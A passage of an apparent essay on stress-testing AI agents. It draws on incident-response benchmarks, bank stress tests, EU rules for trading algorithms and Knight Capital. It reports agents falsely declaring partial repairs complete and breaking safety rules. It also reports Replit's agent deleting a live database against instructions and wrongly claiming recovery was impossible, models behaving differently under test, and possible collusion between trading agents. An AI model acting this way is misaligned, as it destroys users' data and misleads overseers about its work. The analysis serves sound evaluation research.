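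Newer models find causes more often. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 47% and GPT-5.5 at about 46% on a version of ITBench. This version uses saved records of outages and tests only whether models can find the cause, not whether they would have repaired anything.

In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% across all its reasoning settings, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. The best single configuration reached 64.3%. Across eight models, the success rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled.

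The agents usually found a correct first step quickly, at a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour. In 55% of runs they carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 41% of those runs failed. About half of these failures came from stopping too early, for example while a backlog was still draining. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after it had fixed it.

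A fault that an agent fails to repair may still be repairable. Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### One bad image from start to finish

A server fetches software as an "image", a packaged copy of the program, and a tag specifies which version to fetch. Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which they changed a tag so that a service received a bad image. The correct repair is to roll the service back to its previous version.

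Nobody tells the agent that a fault has occurred. Every two minutes it receives the history of alerts and has 110 seconds to act. It can read logs, performance figures and source code, restart or roll back services, and change settings. Because other faults are active at the same time, many alerts could belong to more than one fault.

In the first run, the bad image reached an online shop's checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent sorts alerts with fixed rules and then calls a language model once for a diagnosis and a plan. It identified the right service and rolled it back at minute 65. The health check was passing again by minute 70 and kept passing until the testers removed the fault at minute 72.

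In the second run, in a different shop, Claude Code also identified the affected service. But it made two useless configuration changes and then tried a third, which the test's safety layer rejected. Claude Code rolled the service back at minute 52. The testers removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so Claude Code earned no credit for the repair.

The score for each fault is:

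(a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

Here, a is 1 if the agent matched alerts to the fault, b is 1 if it located the cause, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise. Keep-agent's run earned the full point for this fault. An agent that locates a fault but repairs it too late earns two-thirds of a point. The benchmark averages these scores over all the faults and halves the result if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test system.

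The low repair rates in SRE-Marathon are therefore partly due to the testers removing each fault after four to twelve minutes. In a real system, a bad image would stay until somebody dealt with it. Claude Code's late rollback would probably have worked there, though customers would have waited longer to buy anything.

A wrong repair could have been much worse than a late one. Suppose a shop runs in two data centres, each receiving 600 requests a second and able to handle 1,000. The bad image breaks checkout in one of them, but the agent concludes that the whole data centre is failing and moves all its traffic to the other. That data centre now receives 1,200 requests a second and drops 200. If customers' browsers retry each dropped request a second later, the load rises to 1,400 in the next second and 1,600 in the one after. Searching and logging in now fail too, although the bad image never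 affected them, and rolling back checkout no longer ends the outage.

Tian and colleagues measure this kind of harm by adding up the failed and slow requests and comparing the total with that of a run with the same faults but no agent. The worst agent, which used Kimi K2.5, raised the total to 150.5% of the no-agent total. The same design running on GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 93.5%, and the best agent lowered it to 77.4%. A developer who changes the model behind a repair agent should therefore rerun the whole test, even if the rest of the agent stays the same.

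### New kinds of fault, and several at once

An agent's first serious outage may involve a fault that no tester has injected. Clark and colleagues provide some evidence on how agents handle unfamiliar faults by dividing their problems into three groups: problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, problems that place similar faults in different software, and problems with kinds of fault that neither older test contained. The table shows how often agents both explained and repaired the fault, first without noise and then with it.

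| Agent | Faults from older tests | Similar faults, different software | New kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 60.8%, 52.0% | 70.5%, 56.6% | 28.2%, 48.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 57.8%, 51.0% | 61.2%, 50.4% | 15.4%, 17.9% |
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 63.7%, 45.1% | 58.9%, 44.2% | 17.9%, 10.3% |

The agents' success rates held up well on similar faults in other software but fell considerably on new kinds of fault, except that Claude Code's drop almost disappeared when noise was present. Noise should make the work harder, so this result is probably partly due to chance. The group of new faults has only 13 problems, with three runs of each.

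The comparison also mixes novelty with difficulty. The new group includes failing hardware and faults that interact, which would be hard even for an agent that had practised on them. A fault that is new to a benchmark may still have appeared in a model's training data.

In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. The three agents in the table each attempted this problem three times without noise, and none identified the nature of the fault in any run. The agents blamed the application or its users, and Clark and colleagues report that no agent proposed checking the disk in the runs they examined.

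Another problem combined a time limit of only 50 milliseconds with up to 30 retries per request. At 3,000 requests a second, the servers could face 93,000 attempts a second, and the overload continues after its original trigger is gone. In problems of this type, agents usually found the bad setting but never identified both interacting causes.

A developer can separate the effect of a fault's novelty from that of its difficulty by leaving out one family of faults, such as disk errors, when writing the agent's instructions and repair procedures. A second version of the agent practises on that family. If both versions then face the same new disk faults, the difference in their results shows how much the practice mattered. Repeating this for several families would give a rough idea of how the agent handles unfamiliar faults, although only from families that somebody had thought of.

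In Incident-Arena's tasks with two or more simultaneous faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs, and just 15 of those runs passed. The agents declared 549 of these partial repairs complete. An operator who trusted these reports would have stopped looking for the remaining faults.

Load also affects how well agents handle faults. In SRE-Marathon, one agent based on Kimi K2.5 fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in runs with about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so load may not explain the whole drop. As faults accumulated, the agent's incident reports rose from about 4 to 36 per call, but it took few additional actions. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and a fixed set of rules with no language model did as well as any. The test used fairly cheap models, so a stronger one might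 do better.

All five tests put one agent or team of agents in charge of one system. In a real cloud outage, thousands of customers' agents might move their work to the same backup region within minutes and overload it. A tester could start to examine this by running fifty copies of a shop, each with its own agent, on shared backup servers with room for only thirty.

### When the agent loses its model

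A repair agent is itself a computer service that can fail. It usually depends on a model running in another company's data centre and on the network connection to it.

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT, Claude and many other services unreachable for many users for several hours. Cloudflare traced the failure to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software. The software crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. At first the network repeatedly recovered and failed, because Cloudflare's system produced a new file every five minutes and only some were bad.

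ChatGPT and Claude come from different companies, but both relied on Cloudflare. A backup model is less useful if it shares a network with the main one. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared network, both are down at once for more than four hours a year. The shared failure may also be the outage that the agent is supposed to repair.

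Incident-Arena offers some accidental evidence of lost support. Fu and colleagues describe one model, Muse Spark 1.3, as "starved by its provider", and in over a third of its failures it never declared the task finished. Some providers' security filters also blocked legitimate repairs partway through. The testers retried up to three times and then counted a failure. Such a block would affect a company in the middle of an outage in much the same way as a broken connection.

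Across all the models, 325 runs ended because the agent ran out of time or steps, and the agent had repaired the system in only eight of them. Agents that run out of time are often already in difficulty, so this rate may not apply to an agent cut off at a random moment. Even so, a tester should not assume that an interrupted repair is nearly complete.

To test interruptions properly, a tester should cut the connection to the model after each command that changes the system. Suppose an agent moves a shop's database to a healthy server in four steps:

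1. Stop accepting orders.
2. Copy the database.
3. Connect the shop to the copy.
4. Accept orders again.

If the tester cuts the connection to the model after step 1, 2 or 3, the shop takes no orders, which may be worse than the original fault. After each cut, the tester leaves the system alone for fifteen minutes, compares the harm to customers with a run that had no agent, and then restores the connection. A good agent checks what has already happened before it continues. An agent that had finished all four steps but lost its memory of them might copy the old database again and overwrite new orders.

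The tester also has to look for leftovers, such as temporary passwords and duplicate servers. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked for these after 12 kinds of infrastructure task. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. The checks covered different tasks, so the percentages do not track the same repairs. These tests did not include a provider outage, and an agent interrupted by one would probably leave more behind.

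Ordinary software can reduce the damage, for example by reversing a temporary change after ten minutes unless the agent renews it. In the database example, the shop would start accepting orders again even if the model never came back online. This safeguard also needs testing at each step, because reopening the shop while the copy is incomplete could lose orders.

Losing a tool can be nearly as serious as losing the model. In ITBench, GPT-4o repaired 11.4% of scenarios overall but only 2.9% of those without traces, the records that follow a request from one service to the next. Testers should remove tools like tracing partway through a repair as well as at the start, since an agent may keep relying on the last data it saw. If the model provider fails for everyone, human staff also have to take over repairs, and they may face a backlog like the one at Waymo.

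### An agent that deleted live data

Agents have caused serious failures themselves. Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its code controls after several outages, including one caused by AI. The details of the July 2025 Replit database deletion are more useful for designing a test.

The database belonged to an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent later reported that it had run the delete command after database queries came back empty. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

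A tester can tell an agent to change nothing, then make a copied database return empty results for a few minutes while the data remains intact. A safe agent reports the problem and waits. If the agent tries to rebuild or delete the database, the developer has found the unsafe behaviour without losing anybody's data. The tester should also check the agent's account of the damage against the backups, because a false claim that recovery is impossible could stop people from trying to restore the data.

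Replit's separation of databases protects live data even from an agent that fails this test. For actions that agents must take on live systems, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends increasing their authority only when tests at the same level of authority show recovery with acceptable side effects. An agent that has reliably rolled back services in a realistic copy could then do so in the live system without approval, but it would still need a person's permission to delete data.

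## Bank stress tests as a model for testing agents

Researchers and developers chose the crises in all the tests described so far, and a developer who picks its own crisis can pick an easy one. Bank supervisors have tried to solve this problem since the 2008 financial crisis. They write one scenario, apply it to every large bank, and can make the weak ones hold more capital. Their tests have a longer record than any test of AI agents, and that record includes some expensive failures.

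### From scenario to pass mark

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors express it as a share of the bank's assets, usually after giving risky assets more weight. A stress test estimates how much capital would remain after a severe recession.

The supervisor sets a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and share prices over two or three years. Statistical models estimate the resulting loan defaults and trading losses. The bank's ordinary income covers part of the losses, and the rest comes out of its capital. The supervisor then compares the bank's lowest capital ratio over that period with a pass mark. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes the American standard at the time, which included a core capital ratio of at least 5% throughout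 nine quarters of stress.

Suppose a bank has $60 billion of mortgages, $40 billion of business loans and $10 billion of capital. For simplicity, all its assets have the same weight and their total stays at $100 billion.

| | Defaults as the model forecasts | Four times as many mortgage defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Income before losses | +$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
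| Mortgages (5% or 20% default, and the bank loses 40% of each) | −$1.2 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Business loans (10% default, and the bank loses 60% of each) | −$2.4 billion | −$2.4 billion |
| Trading losses | −$1.4 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| Capital at the end | $7.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Capital ratio | 7.0% (pass) | 3.4% (fail) |

The recession is the same in both columns, and only the model's forecast of the share of homeowners who stop paying differs. The bank fails once that share exceeds about 13%. A supervisor can therefore choose a harsh recession and still run an easy test if the model's forecast is too low.

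Since 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used the stress test result to set each bank's capital requirement. A bank whose capital ratio falls by three points in the test, as in the first column, must hold roughly three points of capital above the ordinary minimum in normal times.

The same steps would work for a trading agent, with a path of prices as the scenario and the owner's remaining money as the result. For a robotaxi fleet, spare remote staff would be the equivalent of capital, and the company would fail the test once requests for help from its cars came in faster than the staff could answer them.

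### Twenty-four passes in a row

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. In June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of these loans. A 1992 law created their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade developing the test. When it took effect in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

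Every quarter, each company had to show that its capital would last through ten years of heavy credit losses and large changes in interest rates. The law required 30% more capital on top of that to cover management and operational risk. OFHEO based the severity of the credit losses on the worst regional experience it could find on record, which was for loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.

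Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both held more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters, the last of which ended on 30 June 2008. On 6 September the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed in well-documented ways. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. If OFHEO had refitted the same model to new data each quarter, expected defaults would have risen substantially from 2005. If it had also added borrowers' credit scores and loan paperwork, the test would have shown a capital shortage a year before the rescue.

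OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and then fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the actual crash. Given the actual path of prices, the improved model would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, but nobody knew that path then. The earlier warning from updating the model is better evidence of an avoidable mistake, because OFHEO could have collected newer loan data at the time.

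Frame and colleagues do not treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because holding enough capital for every imaginable fall in prices could cost more than the added stability is worth. That seems a fair defense of how far prices fell in the scenario, but it is strange for a stress scenario to begin with two and a half years of rising prices.

OFHEO's outdated model is the closer parallel for AI agents. A simulator built from recent markets will also become outdated, and developers replace the models behind their agents much more often than OFHEO updated its test, so an old passing result may no longer apply to the current market or the current agent.

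### Failures outside the test

A test can also measure the wrong resource. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published results for 90 banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a core capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the 5% pass mark. In October the Belgian government bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the group began to break up. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and lenders had become unwilling to renew it. The test had compared losses with capital, so passing it did not show that Dexia could keep borrowing.

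An agent can fail in the same way. A trading agent may have enough money to survive a 40% fall in prices and still be unable to trade if its broker stops responding. A test result expressed only in dollars would not show this.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, never took the supervisory stress test, though it is sometimes cited as another bank that passed. The Federal Reserve found in its April 2023 review of the failure that the bank would not have faced the test until 2024, because the rules gave growing banks several years before their first one.

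Even if Silicon Valley Bank had taken the 2022 stress test, the test probably would not have exposed its main problem. The bank held large amounts of long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In that year's severe scenario, long-term rates fell and short-term rates stayed near zero. In reality, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 4.5% within a year, and the losses on the bonds helped to destroy the bank. If $90 billion of bonds lose about 6% of their market value for each one-point rise in rates, a three-point rise removes roughly $16 billion. A one-point fall adds about $5.4 billion, so the bonds would have looked like protection in a recession with falling rates.

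Supervisors sensibly chose falling rates, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession. But a single scenario can only move rates in one direction. OFHEO's law had required two scenarios, one with rising rates and one with falling rates, and that requirement is worth keeping even though the test failed. An evaluator of trading agents could similarly run one crash in which the safest assets rise and another in which they fall together with shares.

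### What the tests achieved

In early 2009 the US government stress-tested the 19 largest American banking groups and required ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion of capital. Investors widely regarded the results as credible, and uncertainty about the banks declined. Frame and colleagues consider it critical to this success that banks that fell short were eligible for capital from the Treasury if they could not raise it privately. The government could therefore publish bad results without leaving the weakest banks with no way to get the capital they needed.

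Extra capital also helps in crises unlike the test scenario. A bank that holds more because of a hypothetical housing crash can use the same money to cover losses from a war or a fraud. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) concluded from that year's test that British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions became materially worse than expected. That conclusion applies only to the kinds of shock in the test.

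It makes sense to turn agents' test results into reserves wherever possible. If a simulated blackout shows that a company's remote staff can't keep up, the company should hire more, and those people will also be useful in an earthquake. But cash reserves do not stop a trading agent from selling at the wrong moment, and extra staff cannot help if the communication network is down.

The other advantage is that an outside body sets the severity, which also makes the banks' results comparable. But independence is not enough. OFHEO was an outside body with a legal mandate, and it still applied a mild scenario for six years. It also needed a duty to revise the test and enough freedom to do so quickly.

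### Publishing the exam

The law required OFHEO to disclose its entire model, so it printed the scenarios, equations and parameters in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier version of their study, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) presented the case as a lesson about disclosure. They suggested that publishing the model may help explain why OFHEO never updated it, since every material change would have been administratively cumbersome.

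Publishing a test also lets firms see which risks it ignores. OFHEO's model did not include credit scores or loan paperwork. Suppose such a model treats two mortgages as identical, but one borrower has proved their income and the other hasn't. If the riskier loan pays half a point more interest, a company that knows the model can earn more by choosing that loan, without raising its capital requirement.

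The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosing more about its stress tests. Banking groups sued it in December 2024, arguing that it should have opened its models and scenarios to public comment. In October 2025 it proposed to publish both for comment before using them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the proposal. He had warned that disclosure would help banks adapt to the test and make it less effective.

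In February 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized its 2026 stress test scenario for 32 large banks, in which unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. It also decided to leave the banks' stress-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models, which meant that the 2026 test could not change any bank's requirement.

The case for disclosure is strong. Outsiders cannot correct mistakes in a secret model, and a bank may have to hold billions of dollars because of one mistake. Outside experts might have pressed a supervisor to replace a model fitted to loans from before 1998. But OFHEO's model was public for the whole period, so disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will fix a model's mistakes.

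Disclosure is riskier in a test of AI agents than in a bank stress test. A published crash scenario may enter the training data of the next model, which can then recall the best response, just as current models recall the recovery of 2020. A developer can also train an agent directly on the published cases.

An authority could publish its method, its pass marks and the previous year's cases, and keep the new cases secret until the test. It could also require developers to submit a fixed version of the agent before seeing the new cases. Bank supervisors impose a similar restriction when they test a bank's assets as they stood on an earlier date, so the bank cannot improve its result by selling its riskiest assets after reading the scenario. Developers could still prepare for the general type of test, which is partly what the authority wants.

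### What the bank would do next

Another weakness of OFHEO's test matters more for agents than for banks. The test assumed "no new business", so it covered only mortgages the two companies already owned or guaranteed. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 were the main cause of their collapse, and a test at the end of 2006 could not have included them, even with a perfect model of the older loans. Policymakers had debated in the 1990s whether to add future lending. They decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, because they would have had to guess how many loans the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be.

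Most bank tests still make an assumption of this kind, holding the bank's size or mix of business roughly constant while calculating whether it survives. This simplification is reasonable for a bank with thousands of loans it can't sell quickly, but in a test of an agent it leaves out most of what an evaluator wants to know.

Suppose a trading agent holds $100,000 of shares and prices fall by 30%. A test that assumes the agent doesn't react gives a loss of $30,000. If the agent instead sells everything after the first 10%, it loses $10,000. If it borrows at that point to double its holding, it owns $180,000 of shares, which then lose another 22%, bringing its total loss to $50,000. The starting position and the scenario are the same in each case, so the agent's choice accounts for the whole difference.

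Ordinary bank tests also cover only part of what makes a crisis different. They apply extreme inputs and a shock that hits every bank at once. But the supervisor usually calculates each bank's losses separately, so one bank's sales do not lower the prices that another bank receives. The tests also leave out failures of the bank's computers and staff, unless a separate operational test covers them.

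The Bank of England tried to include firms' behaviour in its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which it completed in November 2024. It asked about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and asset managers, what they would do in a sudden ten-day market shock. In a further round, firms could respond to how the market and other firms had behaved.

Some of the plans clashed. Investment funds expected to borrow more cash from banks than the banks were willing to lend. Several types of investor also planned to sell British corporate bonds into a market with too few buyers. But the exercise also found that the market for British government bonds would be more resilient than in its 2022 crisis, partly because pension funds' investment vehicles held larger reserves.

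Separate tests cannot reveal such a clash. For example, three funds might each plan to borrow £4 billion from the same banks, which are willing to lend £5 billion in total. Each fund would pass a test that assumes the others don't need money. If all three need to borrow at once, they are £7 billion short and have to sell assets.

This exercise is a better model for testing agents than the usual test of a bank's capital. However, it relied on firms' staff to say what they expected to do, and people under pressure may act differently. Agents could help to solve this problem, because a supervisor can run an agent through the simulated shock, record its orders, and repeat the test a hundred times.

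### Hall's case for testing reactions

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system, described the problem before firms were using such agents widely. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) presents a thought experiment about a trading program called Val, a deep neural network that buys assets when they look cheap and sells them when they look expensive. Hall stressed that he was not seeing such agents in the market.

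Val does well for years in a stable market. Investors move their money to it, and human competitors leave. Once firms agree on the best design, there is little reward for funding a different one, so Val's rivals probably come to resemble it. By the time conditions change in a way that Val cannot handle, a large part of the market depends on it. In this account, a clean record leaves the crisis failure rate unknown and also raises the amount of money at risk when the crisis arrives.

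Hall compares this with LTCM, the hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates. LTCM prospered in the mid-1990s, and other firms hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades. The Asian and Russian crises then nearly destroyed the fund. The comparison supports his point about crowding, although it also shows that people can crowd into similar trades without neural networks. Hall acknowledges that a market of AI traders could be as diverse as the human one.

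He also worries about sudden changes in an agent's response. Researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might similarly turn "buy" into "strong sell", and a supervisor would struggle to tell an error from a valid signal. In a summary of the speech, the law firm Ashurst says stress tests should therefore use adversarial techniques to look for abrupt reactions, and establish how the agent responds as well as whether the firm remains solvent.

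A supervisor can often assume that a 20% fall in house prices does more damage to a bank than a 10% fall, and estimate the effects of falls in between. An agent may hold its shares when prices fall by 5% or 10% but sell everything when they fall by 7%, for example because the pattern of prices resembles something in its training. Testing only the 5% and 10% falls would miss this. An evaluator should therefore test many small variations of each scenario, including different orders of events and slightly different news.

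Hall would not rely on the agent alone, however well it had been tested. He wants stop limits inside the trading system, and human oversight with a kill switch outside it. He also describes a less dangerous option: using deep learning to find trading ideas and simpler, more predictable programs to carry them out. He believed that firms were already doing this in 2024. The final program would be much easier to test, but developers of delegated agents are trying to sell something more flexible.

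### The British debate

British MPs began to press for AI stress tests after a parliamentary inquiry. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet, but that herding could become one (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

In January 2026, the Committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of exposing the public to potential serious harm through a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Committee called on both bodies to conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct supervision by the end of 2026.

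Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a dedicated AI test. She listed work in progress, including scenarios for the economic effects of AI investment and the Bank's simulations of herding through Project Logos. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two severe cyber scenarios for firms to use in their own tests.

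Meg Hillier, the Committee's chair, gave the Bank partial credit and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). A Treasury minister said the government expected to decide this year which suppliers to supervise first.

The Committee and the Bank were partly talking about different tests. A collapse in the share prices of AI companies is a market shock caused by AI, but banks could face it even if they used no agents. An attacker with a powerful AI model is a threat to banks' computers. Neither scenario would show how a bank's own trading agent behaves in a crash. The Bank's herding simulations come closest to testing this, but they use agents built by researchers.

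In *Agents of change*, a June speech at a European Central Bank conference, Breeden (2026) applied the Bank of England's experience of multi-round exercises to AI trading and argued that AI made such work more important. She suggested that market-wide guardrails could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Central banks might also build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how its members interact. She noted that requiring a person to approve every action by an agent is probably unrealistic, and that some models behave differently in tests.

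Agents that can recognise tests are a serious problem for any official AI stress test. Bank executives also know when their bank is being tested, but the supervisor can check their figures against the accounts. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to compare its orders in the test with its orders on the most volatile days in its live record.

By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups.

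### Plans and work in progress

Official plans are most advanced for cyber attacks and service outages. In October an industry-wide exercise simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, and the Bank of England will add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Plans for AI-driven trading are less definite. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI turmoil was one option for the next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not made a decision.

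| Work | Status in early December 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for AI investment and adoption | Under way | Effects on the economy and markets |
| Project Logos | Under way | Which features make simulated AI traders herd |
| System-wide exercise on private markets | Under way, due to finish in 2027 | Firms' reactions to a recession in which AI companies also lose value |
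| Exercise on several AI-related cyber incidents at once | Planned for December 2026 | How well financial authorities coordinate |
| Cyber and operational stress test with frontier AI | Planned for 2027 | How firms restore disrupted services |
| System-wide exercise on AI turmoil | Under discussion | Possibly herding, depending on the design |
| Market-wide limits or kill switches for AI trading | Being explored | Not a test, though the Bank would need to test them |

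None of these plans, as announced, requires a firm to run its own trading agent through a simulated crash. Separate European rules on trading software do require firms to test their systems, but they don't provide for testing different firms' agents together.

The Bank can reasonably reply that few important agents exist to test yet. In a survey it published with the FCA in October, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The FPC thinks firms have so far made limited use of such agents in systemically important functions. Cyber attacks are a more immediate danger. In the Bank and FCA's research, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have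 a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

But low adoption is a weak reason to postpone the first exercise, though it is a good reason to keep it small. Breeden expects that trading firms' use of autonomous AI could change quickly, while tests take time to develop. OFHEO took almost ten years to develop one, and the present private markets exercise is only the second of its kind in Britain. If the Bank waits until agents handle a large share of trading, a crash may happen before it has any test results.

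A handful of firms could start by running their agents through the 2024 market shock in a closed simulation and giving the Bank the orders the agents place. The Bank could combine these orders without showing any firm another's strategy, then return the resulting prices for a second round. It already has human-run firms' answers to a similar shock, so it could check whether the agents would try to borrow from the same banks, and whether they would do it faster.

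## European stress-test rules for trading algorithms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run a stress test every year. It covers firms whose software decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The test is far simpler than a bank's, and the regulation does not specify a recession or market crash to simulate.

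A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from its live systems before using it, and someone designated by senior management must approve the release. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions". The firm also sets limits in advance on how many securities the algorithm may trade, the size of its orders and positions, and how many exchanges it may use.

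During trading, software must block orders that are too large or too far from set prices, and alerts must go off within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs "kill functionality", a way to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Once a year, the firm's risk managers review its algorithms and safeguards in a self-assessment, and senior managers approve their report. The regulation does not require outside approval.

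### Twice the busiest six months

Article 10 makes the stress test part of this yearly review. A firm must run its systems at twice its highest message volume and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months. Messages, both sent and received, include new orders, changes and cancellations.

Suppose a shock brings a firm 50 million messages in a day. The table uses invented numbers to compare this load with the firm's last stress test.

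| | Test after a calm half-year | Test after a half-year with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day in those six months | 10 million messages | 50 million messages |
| Load in the Article 10 test | 20 million | 100 million |
| Load on the day of the new shock | 2.5 times the test | Half the test |

The test is therefore hardest just after a crisis and easiest after a long calm, when a firm has the least recent experience of heavy trading. The yearly schedule makes this worse, because a firm that runs its test each December looks back only to June and never counts a crash in March. Exchanges must start their tests from a stricter baseline, the highest number of messages in the previous five years, according to the rules reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service.

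Article 10 also doesn't specify whether to measure the peak per day, per minute or per second. Twenty million messages spread evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours come to about 650 a second. If half of them arrive within ten minutes, the rate in those minutes is nearly 17,000 a second. A careful engineer would test the higher rate, but a firm could argue that testing the lower one satisfies the wording.

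### What a load test leaves out

The two required tests check whether a firm's computers and safeguards keep working under heavy load. That matters in a crash, because a loss limit is useless if the program that enforces it is running ten minutes behind. But the tests don't check whether the algorithm's decisions make sense, so an agent that sells everything at the bottom of the market can pass both.

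Bad decisions don't necessarily produce much traffic. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline caused a crash but triggered fewer than two orders a second.

Article 10 specifies only one unfamiliar input, high volume. Each firm tests alone, so the results cannot show herding. Doubling the number of messages in a separate test system also does not show how a firm's own orders would move prices.

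The regulation covers the loss of tools and human help better. Firms must plan for the loss of systems, staff, data and outside suppliers, and test those plans every year. If an agent runs on another company's language model, that company is an outside supplier, so the firm should have to show what would happen to its open positions if the model became unavailable. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

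The regulation comes closest to testing an algorithm's decisions when it requires the firm to ensure that the algorithm works "effectively" under stress. But it sets no scenario or pass mark for this, and the firm designs the tests itself, so it can choose a mild scenario.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error in enough detail to test the European rules against it, although those rules did not exist yet and would not have applied to Knight's American business.

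Knight was updating its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that turned it on. The old program was supposed to stop once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares without retesting the program.

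When the market opened, 212 small customer orders set off the old program. It kept sending new orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. While trying to fix the router as it traded, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program there too.

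This was a shock to the market as well as to Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

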